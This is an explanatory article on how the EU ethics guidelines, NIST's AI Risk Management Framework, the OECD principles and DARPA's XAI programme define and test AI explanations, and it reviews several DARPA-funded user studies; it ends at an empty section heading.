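# Explainability in government frameworks for trustworthy AI: the EU ethics guidelines, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the DARPA XAI programme

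## Trustworthy-AI frameworks and what it means to check an explanation

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can get an account of how a system works or why it produced a particular output. Governments took up the subject in the late 2010s because many new AI systems relied on machine learning. A machine learning system adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than following rules written by a programmer. Its engineers can inspect every number and still be unable to say why it flagged one X-ray but not another. Official documents therefore usually list explainability among the requirements for "trustworthy AI", along with others such as safety, fairness and privacy.

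An explainability requirement is useful only if someone can tell when a system fails to meet it. An inspector can check accuracy fairly easily by running the system on cases with known answers and counting the errors. Explanations are harder to check, since almost any system can attach a sentence beginning with "because" to its output, and the supplier can then claim to have met the requirement. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) reviewed policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK and found that they often rest on coarse notions of explanation. The review attributes this partly to governments' wish to use explanations to manage risk, and partly to the lack of consensus on what a valid explanation is. Vague wording leaves much to the discretion of whoever provides the explanation and makes room for "ethics-washing", which means publicly committing to principles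 without putting them into practice.

### Three official efforts

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018, wrote ethics guidelines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, produced a framework for managing AI risks.

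| | DARPA Explainable AI (XAI) programme | EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | US defence research agency | Independent expert group set up by the European Commission | US standards agency |
| Date | 2017 to 2021 | 8 April 2019 | 26 January 2023 |
| Legal status | Research programme; binds only the teams it pays | Non-binding guidance; not the Commission's position | Voluntary |
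| Audience | Researchers, and through them future developers and military users | Developers and deployers of AI, and others with a stake in it | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI |
| Place of explainability | The whole subject | Part of transparency, one of seven requirements | With interpretability, one of seven characteristics |

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, offered research contracts and cooperative agreements to several teams. On the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA says the work is needed because future "warfighters" will have to manage machine partners that cannot account for their decisions. The two test areas, also drawn from military work, were picking out events of interest in mixed media, as an intelligence analyst does, and controlling an autonomous system on simulated missions.

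The EU guidelines are civilian and much broader in scope. The European Commission's page for them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), records more than 500 comments on the first draft and lists requirements ranging from human oversight to environmental well-being. Explainability falls under transparency, where the guidelines call for explanations suited to the person receiving them. The Commission publishes the text, but the opinions in it are the expert group's own, and the guidelines create no legal duties.

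The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write its framework. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it is being revised. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which bears on explainability.

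NIST's guidance reflects the difficulty of checking explanations. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter that sets out the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, NIST asks organisations to pair any accuracy figure with a clearly defined and realistic test set, but the chapter's passage on explainability does not name a test. For all seven characteristics, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

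### The OECD principles

Governments that write rules on AI share a reference point in the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD Council adopted them on 22 May 2019, six weeks after the EU guidelines appeared, in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and in June 2019 G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. The Council revised the text in November 2023 and again in May 2024, partly to take account of generative AI. An OECD overview lists 47 adherents. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's.

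Under Principle 1.3, "Transparency and explainability", the organisations and people who build or run AI systems should disclose meaningful information about them, in a form that suits the situation and reflects what the technology currently allows. This information should give people a general understanding of AI systems, make them aware when they are dealing with one, enable those affected by a system to understand its output, and enable those harmed by it to challenge that output. To help affected people understand an output, providers should, "where feasible and useful", give plain information on the data, factors, processes or logic behind it.

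That qualifier applies only to the plain account of how a result came about, and the principle does not specify who decides whether an explanation is feasible or useful. The clause on challenging an output has no such exception. It is hard to see how someone could challenge a decision without some account of the factors behind it, so a provider who relies on the exception may fail to comply with the clause on challenges. Principle 1.3 also contains no measure of whether people understand the explanation they receive. National rules have addressed these gaps in different ways, and Giardini and Fischer (2024), in an analysis for the policy monitor Global Trade Alert, describe a "patchwork of regulatory requirements" that implements the principle.

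### A word with several meanings

Part of the trouble is that "explanation" has several meanings. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) argue that AI researchers switch between an everyday sense of the word and a technical one, often without noticing. They borrow the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words that different people use to mean different things. For a philosopher, an explanation answers a why-question; for a specialist in human-computer interaction, it informs a user; and for most developers, it is a tool for finding faults. A method can therefore meet its makers' definition of an explanation without giving the recipient anything useful.

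Their example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. There are at least three good explanations of why it did so, each for a different party and almost useless to the other two. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data. The passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life. A court deciding who pays for the wall wants to know the rules behind the decision and who is responsible for them.

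"Interpretability" is also defined inconsistently. Gilpin and colleagues use it to mean how understandable an explanation is to its audience, Nannini and colleagues use it to mean people's ability to follow a system's inner workings, and NIST uses it to mean the meaning of an output in its context. Two organisations that both call their system interpretable could therefore be reporting unrelated facts.

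Gilpin and colleagues propose asking what an explanation is for, who receives it, and what the system can supply, instead of the broader question of whether the system explains itself.

### Kinds of explanation

The explanation a system can give depends on how its developers built it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. Suppose an online shop decides refunds with three yes-or-no questions: did the parcel come back within 30 days, is the seal unbroken, and did the item cost less than £100? If the shop refuses a refund, the customer can follow the questions to the one that led to the refusal, and that path explains the decision.

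A large neural network is a web of simple calculating units with many learned connections. A person cannot follow how a spam filter built on one reaches a decision. Someone who wants a reason has to construct one afterwards, for instance by deleting words from a blocked email one at a time and noting which deletion lowers the spam score most. The resulting statement ("blocked mainly because of the word 'prize'") is a post hoc explanation. It comes from a procedure separate from the filter, so it can be wrong about how the filter works. Gilpin and colleagues point out that the popular methods of this sort are approximations, and that researchers have fooled them.

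The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Gilpin and colleagues agree that an interpretable model is better, all else being equal, but think that some systems need opaque parts. A self-driving car, for example, may contain a supplier's proprietary model, or may have to react faster than an interpretable model allows. Speed is the stronger reason because it is an engineering constraint, whereas secrecy is a commercial choice that a regulator could refuse to accept.

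Explanations also differ in scope. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision "local" and an explanation of the model's overall behaviour "global". A navigation app gives a local explanation when it reports that an accident on the bridge caused today's detour. A note in the manual saying that the app minimises travel time and ignores tolls is a global explanation. A driver who is late for an appointment wants the local explanation, but a haulage firm choosing an app for two hundred lorries needs the global one. The firm could read reports of individual detours for weeks without learning that the app ignores tolls.

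### Who needs the explanation

In medicine, different audiences have very different needs. Gilpin and colleagues use the example of a hospital system that warns of possible heart failure in a patient.

- The developer wants to find and repair faults. Developers can read technical output, run experiments and make something of a partial explanation.
- The doctor, who operates the system, wants the relevant factors in order of importance, a comparison with other patients, and a sense of how the prognosis would shift if one of the factors changed.
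- The patient is the person affected. Patients may know little of either medicine or machine learning, and may have to decide quickly what to do.
- The regulator looks back over many cases. An explanation at this level has to cover the training data, the design of the system and what the staff did with its warnings, because the regulator's task is to establish who was responsible.

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. As the intermediary between the developer and everyone else, it often has to pass on explanations that it did not produce.

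The official efforts are not all aimed at the same people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report by DARPA's programme manager, lists questions a user would want to ask the machine: "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" These are questions for someone operating the system. A person whom the machine has turned down would ask others, such as whether it used the right facts and where to appeal, which are much closer to the OECD's concern with challenging an output. Under both the EU and NIST texts, explanations should fit the recipient. This covers every audience in principle but leaves the organisation to distinguish between them.

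### Three tests of an explanation

Checking an explanation, whatever its audience, means finding out whether it is faithful (it correctly reports what produced the output), whether the audience understands it, and whether it helps them act better. An explanation can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

A complete print-out of a neural network's internal numbers is perfectly faithful, but no patient could make sense of it. The opposite problem, an explanation that people accept although it tells them nothing, is more worrying because it is harder to notice. Gilpin and colleagues cite an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which people at a photocopier let a stranger go ahead of them about as readily for an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") as for a real one. Langer called such reasons "placebic". The experiment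 measured whether people gave way, not what they understood, and the effect vanished when the stranger had many pages to copy. It does not prove that people will accept any explanation, but it is a good reason not to judge explanations by asking recipients whether they are satisfied.

Suppose a council's software refuses a child a school place, and the letter says that the family lives 1.3 miles away and the cut-off was 1.2. The explanation is true and easy to follow, but it does not help a parent who cannot move house. It would help a parent whose distance the council had measured wrongly, because they could use it to appeal. Whether an explanation helps depends on what the person is trying to do, so this test can only be applied once a purpose has been stated.

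An unfaithful explanation can be useful by luck. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message because of a phrase in it but labels the cause "unknown sender". The user may add the sender to her contacts, and the next message will arrive because the filter lets all contacts through. This solves her problem, but she still has a false picture of the filter, which will mislead her the next time.

For an operator, acting better mostly means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. This is usually called appropriate trust. DARPA's programme page and Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, both refer to users who "appropriately" trust the system, but the statement of the programme's goal that Clancey quotes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* has only "trust". An explanation that makes people trust a bad system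 more would meet the goal as Clancey quotes it but undermine appropriate trust. Gilpin and colleagues call a system that wins confidence in this way "trusted" without being "trustworthy", and compare it to the "dark patterns" that some websites use to steer users against their own interests.

A faithful explanation should sometimes make people stop trusting a model. In one example, a heat map of the image regions that mattered to a cancer classifier highlights the hospital's name printed on the scan. The map accurately reveals a fault in the model. A doctor who understands the map will stop using the classifier, but one who only notes that the system comes with explanations may keep using it. Studies that Nannini and colleagues summarise found habits that make such continued use likely, including confirmation bias and an uncritical attitude to numbers.

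Gilpin and colleagues want explanations to carry something like a nutrition label, with scores for interpretability, accuracy, depth of detail and faithfulness. A label might state, to use an illustrative figure, that a method describes the underlying model correctly 85% of the time. The paper doesn't measure anything itself. Its table of ideal levels for each audience lists high faithfulness for developers and regulators, medium for users, and low for the people a decision affects, whose need is given as "confidence". The low level for affected people is hard to defend. It fits poorly with the paper's own warning about unearned trust, and it would undermine the OECD's aim of letting people challenge an output, since a person given a false reason will prepare an appeal against the wrong thing.

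Each test also needs its own evidence. To check faithfulness, someone with access to the model has to vary the inputs and see whether the outputs change as the explanation implies. To check understanding, a tester has to involve members of the intended audience, for example by asking them to predict what the system will do next. To check whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare people who received it with people who did not, on tasks with known answers. The patient and the parent cannot run any of these checks alone, so they depend on a developer, deployer or regulator to run them and publish the results.

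## How the DARPA programme defined and measured explanations

DARPA's programme paid research teams to build AI systems that could explain their outputs, and to test those explanations on people. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), writing as the programme ended, say that DARPA formulated it in 2015. DARPA spent about a year surveying researchers, published the call for proposals on 10 August 2016 and started work with the chosen teams in May 2017.

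In the call, Gunning describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could print its chain of inference as an explanation. Those systems were expensive to build and worked poorly in real conditions. Machine learning worked much better, but its models had no readable chain of inference to print. The Department of Defense wanted more autonomous systems, and its staff would have to decide when to rely on them.

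### The analyst and the operator

DARPA designed each of its two test areas around a particular user. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches large amounts of video, images and text for events of interest. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, note that such software often raises false alarms and that the patterns it has learned can go out of date. The analyst has to decide which items to report as evidence and which to pursue further. If the software flags a clip as "two trucks performing a loading activity", a label from DARPA's illustration, the analyst needs to know whether it detected crates moving between the trucks or only two trucks parked close together.

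The other user is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle, such as a simulated drone, on a series of missions. In DARPA's plan, the operator gets the explanation afterwards, in an after-action review, and uses it to decide which tasks to give the vehicle next time. In his briefing for bidders, Gunning asked for explanations of high-level decisions that are meaningful to the operator, such as a change of route, not of low-level motor control.

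Both users have a decision to make, so DARPA could ask whether an explanation improved it.

### DARPA's definition

DARPA defined an explainable AI system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. For the analyst, the rationale is why the software flagged a particular clip. The strengths and weaknesses are those of the software as a whole, which might be dependable in daylight but confuse roadworks with loading. Future behaviour includes whether it will flag a similar clip filmed at night.

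Future behaviour is the easiest of these to test, because a user can write down a prediction and compare it with what the system does. The rationale is the hardest, because nobody can simply look up an opaque model's true reason and compare the explanation with it.

Gunning and Aha say that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted effective explanations that make systems understandable to people. Whether a system is explainable in this sense therefore depends on the user as well as the model.

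### Three technical strategies

DARPA funded eleven development teams, and each had to deliver an explainable model and an interface to present the explanations. The call for proposals outlined three example strategies. DARPA wanted a range of methods because it expected the most accurate ones to be the hardest to explain.

The strategy called deep explanation modifies deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, so that the network learns features people can name or learns to generate explanations. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN built such a system to answer questions about pictures. The team matched individual units in the network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the network classifies a picture as a bicycle, the system identifies which labelled units were active and uses their labels to produce the sentence "This is a bicycle because it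 has two wheels and handlebars." It can also highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer, retrieve similar cases from the training data, and give reasons against the alternatives.

Some developers use an interpretable model instead of an opaque network. The University of Texas at Dallas team worked with "tractable probabilistic logic models", a family that includes decision trees. These models combine logical rules with probabilities. A rule might be that a person holding a knife over a carrot is probably chopping it. The team used its models to recognise activities in cooking videos that came with written descriptions. Its interface let users explore the model, correct it and add background knowledge.

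Model induction leaves the original model in place and experiments on it to infer a simpler, approximate model for the purpose of explanation. In its pure form the method treats the original as a black box and looks only at what goes in and what comes out. Charles River Analytics, a research company, opened the box partway, and Gunning accordingly describes its method as working on a "grey box". The method has four steps:

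- The user names concepts that matter in the field.
- The software probes the network to find how it represents those concepts internally.
- The software adds and removes the concepts systematically and records how the network's output changes.
- From these results it builds a causal model, which it presents to the user as a narrative.

The company tried this on a network that detects pedestrians. Experiments on such a network might show that removing "legs" lowers the pedestrian score sharply while removing "bag" hardly affects it.

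### The psychological model

A twelfth team worked on the psychology of explanation. It came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with partners at the firm MacroCognition and at Michigan Technological University. DARPA had asked for a computational model, a program that would predict how effective an explanation would be. That proved too ambitious, so the team instead produced a descriptive model, a diagram of the steps by which an explanation should improve someone's use of a system.

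In the diagram, the user receives an explanation and finds it satisfying or unsatisfying. The explanation revises the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works, and a better mental model improves performance on the task. The user's initial trust or mistrust becomes appropriate trust, and the user then relies on the system where reliance is warranted.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents these links as hypotheses. An analyst could like an explanation and learn nothing from it, or understand the software better and still sort clips no faster. Measuring each stage separately lets researchers see which link fails. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by the same group, calls the diagram "deficient" as a psychological model because people seldom make sense of a system in one pass through fixed stages. It keeps the diagram as a guide to what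 researchers should measure.

### Measuring satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues have two groups judge the explanation itself. Researchers who did not build the system answer seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the explanation is detailed enough and whether it helps the reader use the tool. They are rating what the paper calls the "goodness" of the explanation, apart from any particular user or situation. Users rate their satisfaction after working with the system, by marking on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agree with eight statements, for instance that the explanation seems complete or is useful to their goals.

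The 2023 paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand, and it warns that people may report satisfaction even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

The evidence for the scale is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each statement was relevant to satisfaction, and found reasonable agreement. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of familiar technology. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The gap is large, but with so few raters it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the scale is valid.

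The bad explanations also combined several faults, including missing detail, irrelevant detail and false statements. One, written for the study, was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the route that past storms from the same place took most often. This is clear and plausible but wrong, because the computers simulate the atmosphere region by region. A low rating for such an explanation could mean that the rater noticed the error or just wanted more detail.

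### Measuring the mental model

A tester has to infer a user's mental model from what the user says and does. One quick method is a prediction task, in which the analyst looks at ten new clips, predicts which ones the software will flag, and gives a reason and a level of confidence for each answer. Another is to plant errors in an explanation and ask the user to find them. Users can also draw a diagram of the system or explain it in their own words, which corrects people who overestimate how much they understand.

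To score such an account, the tester breaks it into small units and compares them with those in an expert's account. For a car's cruise control, Hoffman and colleagues divide the expert's explanation into ten concepts, seven relations between concepts, and six propositions, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. The percentage of these that also appear in the user's account indicates how complete the user's mental model is.

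The group recommends using more than one method because their results can differ. It cites one study in which a good diagram was not associated with better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. The second finding is a problem for the IHMC diagram, which shows good performance as the result of a good mental model. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore asks researchers to test the common assumptions that a user who can predict the system must have a good mental model and that task performance can stand in for a test of understanding. For example, an analyst who has noticed that the software flags every clip containing a truck could predict its output perfectly without knowing anything else about it.

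### Measuring performance and trust

Task performance measures how well the user and the system perform together. Researchers can count how many recommendations the analyst sorts correctly in an hour, or how many practice cases the analyst needs to reach a set standard. DARPA also offered "extra credit" for correctability, the user's ability to identify and correct the system's errors.

To measure trust, Hoffman and colleagues assembled a questionnaire of eight statements from existing scales. Users rate how much they agree with statements such as that they are wary of the tool or that they can count on it "to be correct all the time". A higher score means only that the user trusts the tool more. To find out whether that trust is appropriate, researchers also have to know how often the system is right and compare that with when the user relies on it.

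Suppose the video software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. One analyst accepts them all, so he makes 80 correct decisions and reports 20 false alarms. A colleague accepts 75 of the correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, so she makes 90 correct decisions, although she might well rate the software lower for trust.

Trust also changes with experience. Hoffman and colleagues describe a user who starts out sceptical, comes to trust the system after a good explanation, and then loses all confidence when it makes a mistake that no human would make. Further explanations and practice may bring the user back to a sensible level of trust. A single questionnaire at the end of the experiment would not capture these changes, so the group recommends measuring trust repeatedly throughout.

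None of these measures comes with a pass mark, because the standard depends on the application. Hoffman and colleagues compare two surgeons who each succeed in 90% of operations. A lower rate would mean trouble for a specialist in carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist complaint, but 90% would be close to miraculous for a spinal surgeon. They use "metric" to mean a threshold for making decisions, and write that "Metrics come from policy". A government that adopted the IHMC measures would therefore still have to decide how much understanding is enough for each use of AI.

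### Four experimental conditions

DARPA judged explanations by how much they helped human users, which required experiments on people. Gunning and Aha concede that it would be convenient to measure a model's explainability automatically, for instance with a program that counts a model's rules and rates a shorter list as more explainable. DARPA did not accept this as a measure of effectiveness. By its standard, a complicated network with a good interface could succeed, while a list of five rules would fail if the analyst did not understand the terms in it.

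The evaluation plan set out four conditions for these experiments. In three of them, users work with the explainable system, which gives full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, the control, they work with a leading system that was not built to give explanations. Comparing the conditions separates effects that a simple before-and-after test would mix together.

| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
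|---|---|---|
| Full explanations against none, same system | The explanations | Whether explanations help at all |
| Full explanations against partial ones, same system | Particular features of the explanations | Which features help |
| Explainable system without explanations against the non-explainable baseline | The underlying system | What the switch to an explainable system costs or gains |
| Explainable system with full explanations against the baseline | The system and the explanations | Whether the whole package is an improvement |

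A hypothetical example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose analysts sort 70% of clips correctly with the baseline system, 66% with the explainable system when its explanations are off, and 78% when they are on. Changing the system lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and the explanations raise it by 12, for a net gain of 8. A study without the explanations-off condition would find only the net gain and would understate what the explanations contributed. If analysts still score 77% after the developers remove the highlighted image regions, the written reasons account for nearly all of the 12-point gain.

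DARPA planned to use surrogate users, people standing in for analysts and operators. This makes large experiments practical, but the results may not apply to experienced analysts, who know much more about the subject and may need different explanations.

### The Naval Research Laboratory's role

Developers have an interest in finding that their own explanations work. The programme's independent government evaluator was the Naval Research Laboratory, where Aha led the evaluation at the time of his article with Gunning. With help from IHMC, the laboratory prepared an evaluation framework for the first phase, which was planned to last 18 months. The teams used the framework as a template but chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments.

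For the remaining 30 months, DARPA had planned to test the systems on common problems set by the evaluator. It dropped this plan because it came to see more value in trying many approaches on many kinds of problem. As a result, it could not compare the eleven teams' systems on the same tasks.

Each team ran different studies, so the evaluator needed a way to tell sound studies from weak ones. In the programme's final year, a group led by Eric Vorm of the laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" to grade the design of the user studies, not the explanations themselves. It covered the choice of task and users, the hypothesis, the explanations and interface being tested, and the collection and analysis of the data.

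The score indicates how much confidence to place in a study's result, not whether the explanation worked. A study could score well even if it found that the explanation made no difference, while a developer who tested an excellent explanation on a handful of colleagues, without stating a hypothesis, would deserve a poor score.

### Why the measures do not establish faithfulness

DARPA's measures of explanation effectiveness concern what the user thinks, knows and does. They do not by themselves establish that an explanation is faithful.

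The rating of goodness comes closest to testing whether an explanation is true. In slides from October 2019, Hoffman (2019) lists "Veridicality or Fidelity" first among criteria from the research literature. Yet none of the seven questions on the group's checklist is about whether the explanation is true. One is about whether the explanation conveys how accurate the *tool* is. Judges who had only the explanation could not check its truth anyway.

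The test of the mental model has a similar gap. It works well if the standard of comparison is an account by an expert who knows how the system operates. But Hoffman and colleagues note that the standard might just as easily be an explanation generated by the AI system. In that case, a user who had memorised a false explanation would get a perfect score.

Users can also perform well with an explanation that misdescribes how the network reached its answer. One technique in DARPA's call for proposals is to train a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the original network used. Gunning's 2017 progress report gives an example of this kind of explanation: the bird in the picture is a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Suppose the original network had instead recognised the tree bark behind the bird. Most photographs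 of woodpeckers show them on trees, so a user who looks for the red spot will predict the network's answers well and trust it about as much as its record justifies. But her prediction will be wrong when the photograph shows a woodpecker on a lawn.

Under model induction, DARPA's call also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Plausible explanations score well on satisfaction questionnaires, so such a method could do very well on one while providing no information about the model.

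Testing the woodpecker explanation would require painting out the red spot and checking whether the network changed its answer. Charles River's method includes such experiments, but DARPA's common list of measures had no separate entry for them. NIST later made "explanation accuracy" a separate principle. A group given fluent but false explanations would have shown whether users could tell them from true ones, but none of the four experimental conditions included such a group.

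## What DARPA's user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the DARPA programme's experiments, according to a slide presentation by Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its later years. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

The same slide lists the programme's lessons:

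- Users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve users' performance only if the task is hard enough for an explanation to help.
- Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and they are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse.
- Measurements of users can change over time.
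- Letting users advise a system raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone do.

The first lesson is about what people like, which is weak evidence that explanations help them. The other lessons are more useful to someone deciding whether to buy or build an explainable system. But the slide does not give effect sizes or the number of studies behind each lesson, and the one report it cites covers only the programme's first phase and dates from May 2019, two years before the programme ended. The published studies give a better idea of how strong the evidence is.

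### Oregon State: explaining a game-playing program

A team at Oregon State University wanted to know which explanations help ordinary people understand a program that makes a series of decisions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 participants, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. The program played a simple war game, controlling a tank in the middle of a map and attacking one of four quadrants each turn. It had learned through reinforcement learning, playing 30,000 practice games and adjusting its predictions of how many points each attack would bring.

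The researchers tested two kinds of explanation. One was a set of "reward bars". The program has a separate neural network for each of six kinds of reward or penalty, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. To evaluate an attack, it adds up the six predictions:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the six kinds of reward c

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is a possible attack, and *Q* is the total future score that the program predicts. The program chooses the attack with the highest total. The bars show the six separate predictions that determine the move, so they are faithful by construction.

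The other explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the objects that most affect a prediction. The researchers made the maps by changing one thing at a time, such as removing a tank or turning a friendly object into an enemy, and recording how much the prediction changed.

One group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the program's next attack and then saw the actual move, along with any explanation their group received. Their predictions therefore tested what they had learned from earlier turns. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the program worked, which the researchers scored.

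People who had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. The bars also revealed that the program wrongly predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. This fault was left over from training, when the program had sometimes made random moves. Only eight participants noticed it, all of whom had seen the bars.

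No group got better at predicting the program's choices over the session. When the program made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than random guessing. Four decisions were so easy that at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted each correctly. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

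These results fit DARPA's lessons about difficulty and mental effort. The bars accurately showed the basis for each move, but many people who studied them still could not predict what the program would do next.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues found that no combination was best. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, they describe how they came to think that participants were using up their energy working out how to use the explanations. The team therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s. At intervals, participants write down what they think should happen, then what did happen, why it happened and what they have learned from it.

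In a later experiment with a more complicated game, two groups used the same explanations to look for flaws in the AI's reasoning, but only one followed the review procedure. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of its reports were correct. The difference came from the procedure, so an organisation that buys an explainable system may benefit much less from it if staff have no method for using the explanations.

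### Rutgers: explaining X-ray readings by example

A neural network that reads X-rays can show a doctor earlier cases to explain its answer on a new one. The difficulty is in choosing the cases. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, used a method from Rutgers University called Bayesian Teaching, which treats the choice as a teaching problem. The network in their study looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. The method can be written as:

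P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

*Θ* is the network's answer for the new X-ray and *D* is a set of example X-rays from its training data. *P_L(Θ | D)* is the probability that a learner who has seen only those examples would reach the network's answer. *P(D)* limits the choice to sets of four examples, made up of a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case. The method favours the sets most likely to lead the learner to the network's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

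The "learner" in this calculation is a program with the same design as the network, trained on only the four examples. The method assumes that examples that teach such a program will also teach a doctor.

Eight people took part, seven radiology residents and a medical student. For each of eight X-rays, they made their own diagnosis, studied the four examples and then predicted the network's diagnosis. On average, they predicted it correctly for six of the eight X-rays. The researchers had chosen X-rays on which the network was right half the time, so a participant who always expected it to be right would have scored four.

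Six out of eight is a good score, but participants had a lot of help. Before predicting, they saw a heat map of how probable the network considered pneumothorax at each point in the X-ray. The network derives its final answer from those same probabilities, so anyone who could read the map already had most of the answer. The study also can't show how much the explanations added, because no group made predictions without them.

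The doctors then decided whether they would certify the network for use on similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%). Folke and colleagues take this gap as a sign of appropriate trust, but the doctors mostly certified the network when they agreed with its diagnosis, and they gave agreement as a reason in 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. A competent radiologist who saw no explanation could produce a similar gap by approving the network whenever its diagnosis matched her own.

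Participants saw the heat map in all of these cases and the four examples in half of them. The examples made no reliable difference to certification. With eight participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no evidence that the examples improved the doctors' judgement of when to trust the network.

### Berkeley: a driving system that takes advice

*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that puts what its camera records into a sentence, such as "the light is red". The system translates the sentence into a command, such as to stop, which guides the steering and speed. A person can also supply the sentence, which the researchers call advice.

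In a driving simulator, the car failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. Kim and colleagues found that it failed less often when they told it that the light was red or that there was a stop sign. Changing the sentence changed how the car drove, which is also some evidence that the system's sentences are more than commentary added afterwards.

To measure trust, the researchers recruited 20 people online and split them into two groups. One group watched only the car's behaviour. The other also saw a heat map, written explanations, and how the car drove before and after receiving advice. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. Explanations raised the ratings slightly, and showing that the car could take advice raised them significantly.

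DARPA's lesson about advice comes from this study, which had ten responses for each version of the system. The people who rated the advised car had also watched it correct a dangerous mistake, so they may have been responding to the better driving rather than the advice. A comparison with a car that improved by the same amount without advice would have separated the two effects. The ratings also don't show whether anyone became better at judging when to take over driving, which appropriate trust would require.

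### The cost of dropping the common test problems

These studies cannot be ranked against one another. Oregon State scored written descriptions and predictions of moves in a game, Rutgers counted radiologists' predictions and certifications, and Berkeley collected ratings of trust. If a defence agency were choosing between heat maps and selected examples for its image analysts, and one team had reported a large benefit from heat maps and another a small benefit from examples, the difference could be due to the method, the task, the participants or the measure of success. The common problems that DARPA abandoned would have held the last three constant.

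DARPA aimed for variety instead, which was reasonable for an early research programme but left later buyers and regulators without a comparative ranking.

The computational model of explanation, which DARPA also abandoned, might have filled part of the gap. Each new combination of method, task and user still needs its own experiment.

Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek wrote the 2021 retrospective on the programme, according to Clancey's citation. Gunning and Turek had managed the programme, and Vorm worked at the laboratory that evaluated it. They knew the work well but also had a stake in its reputation.

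DARPA sponsored the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK, to gather the teams' research in one public place and pass useful tools on to other organisations. The toolkit has a public website. One of its software packages, xaitk-saliency, produces heat maps for image models and continued as an open-source project after the programme ended.

### The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability

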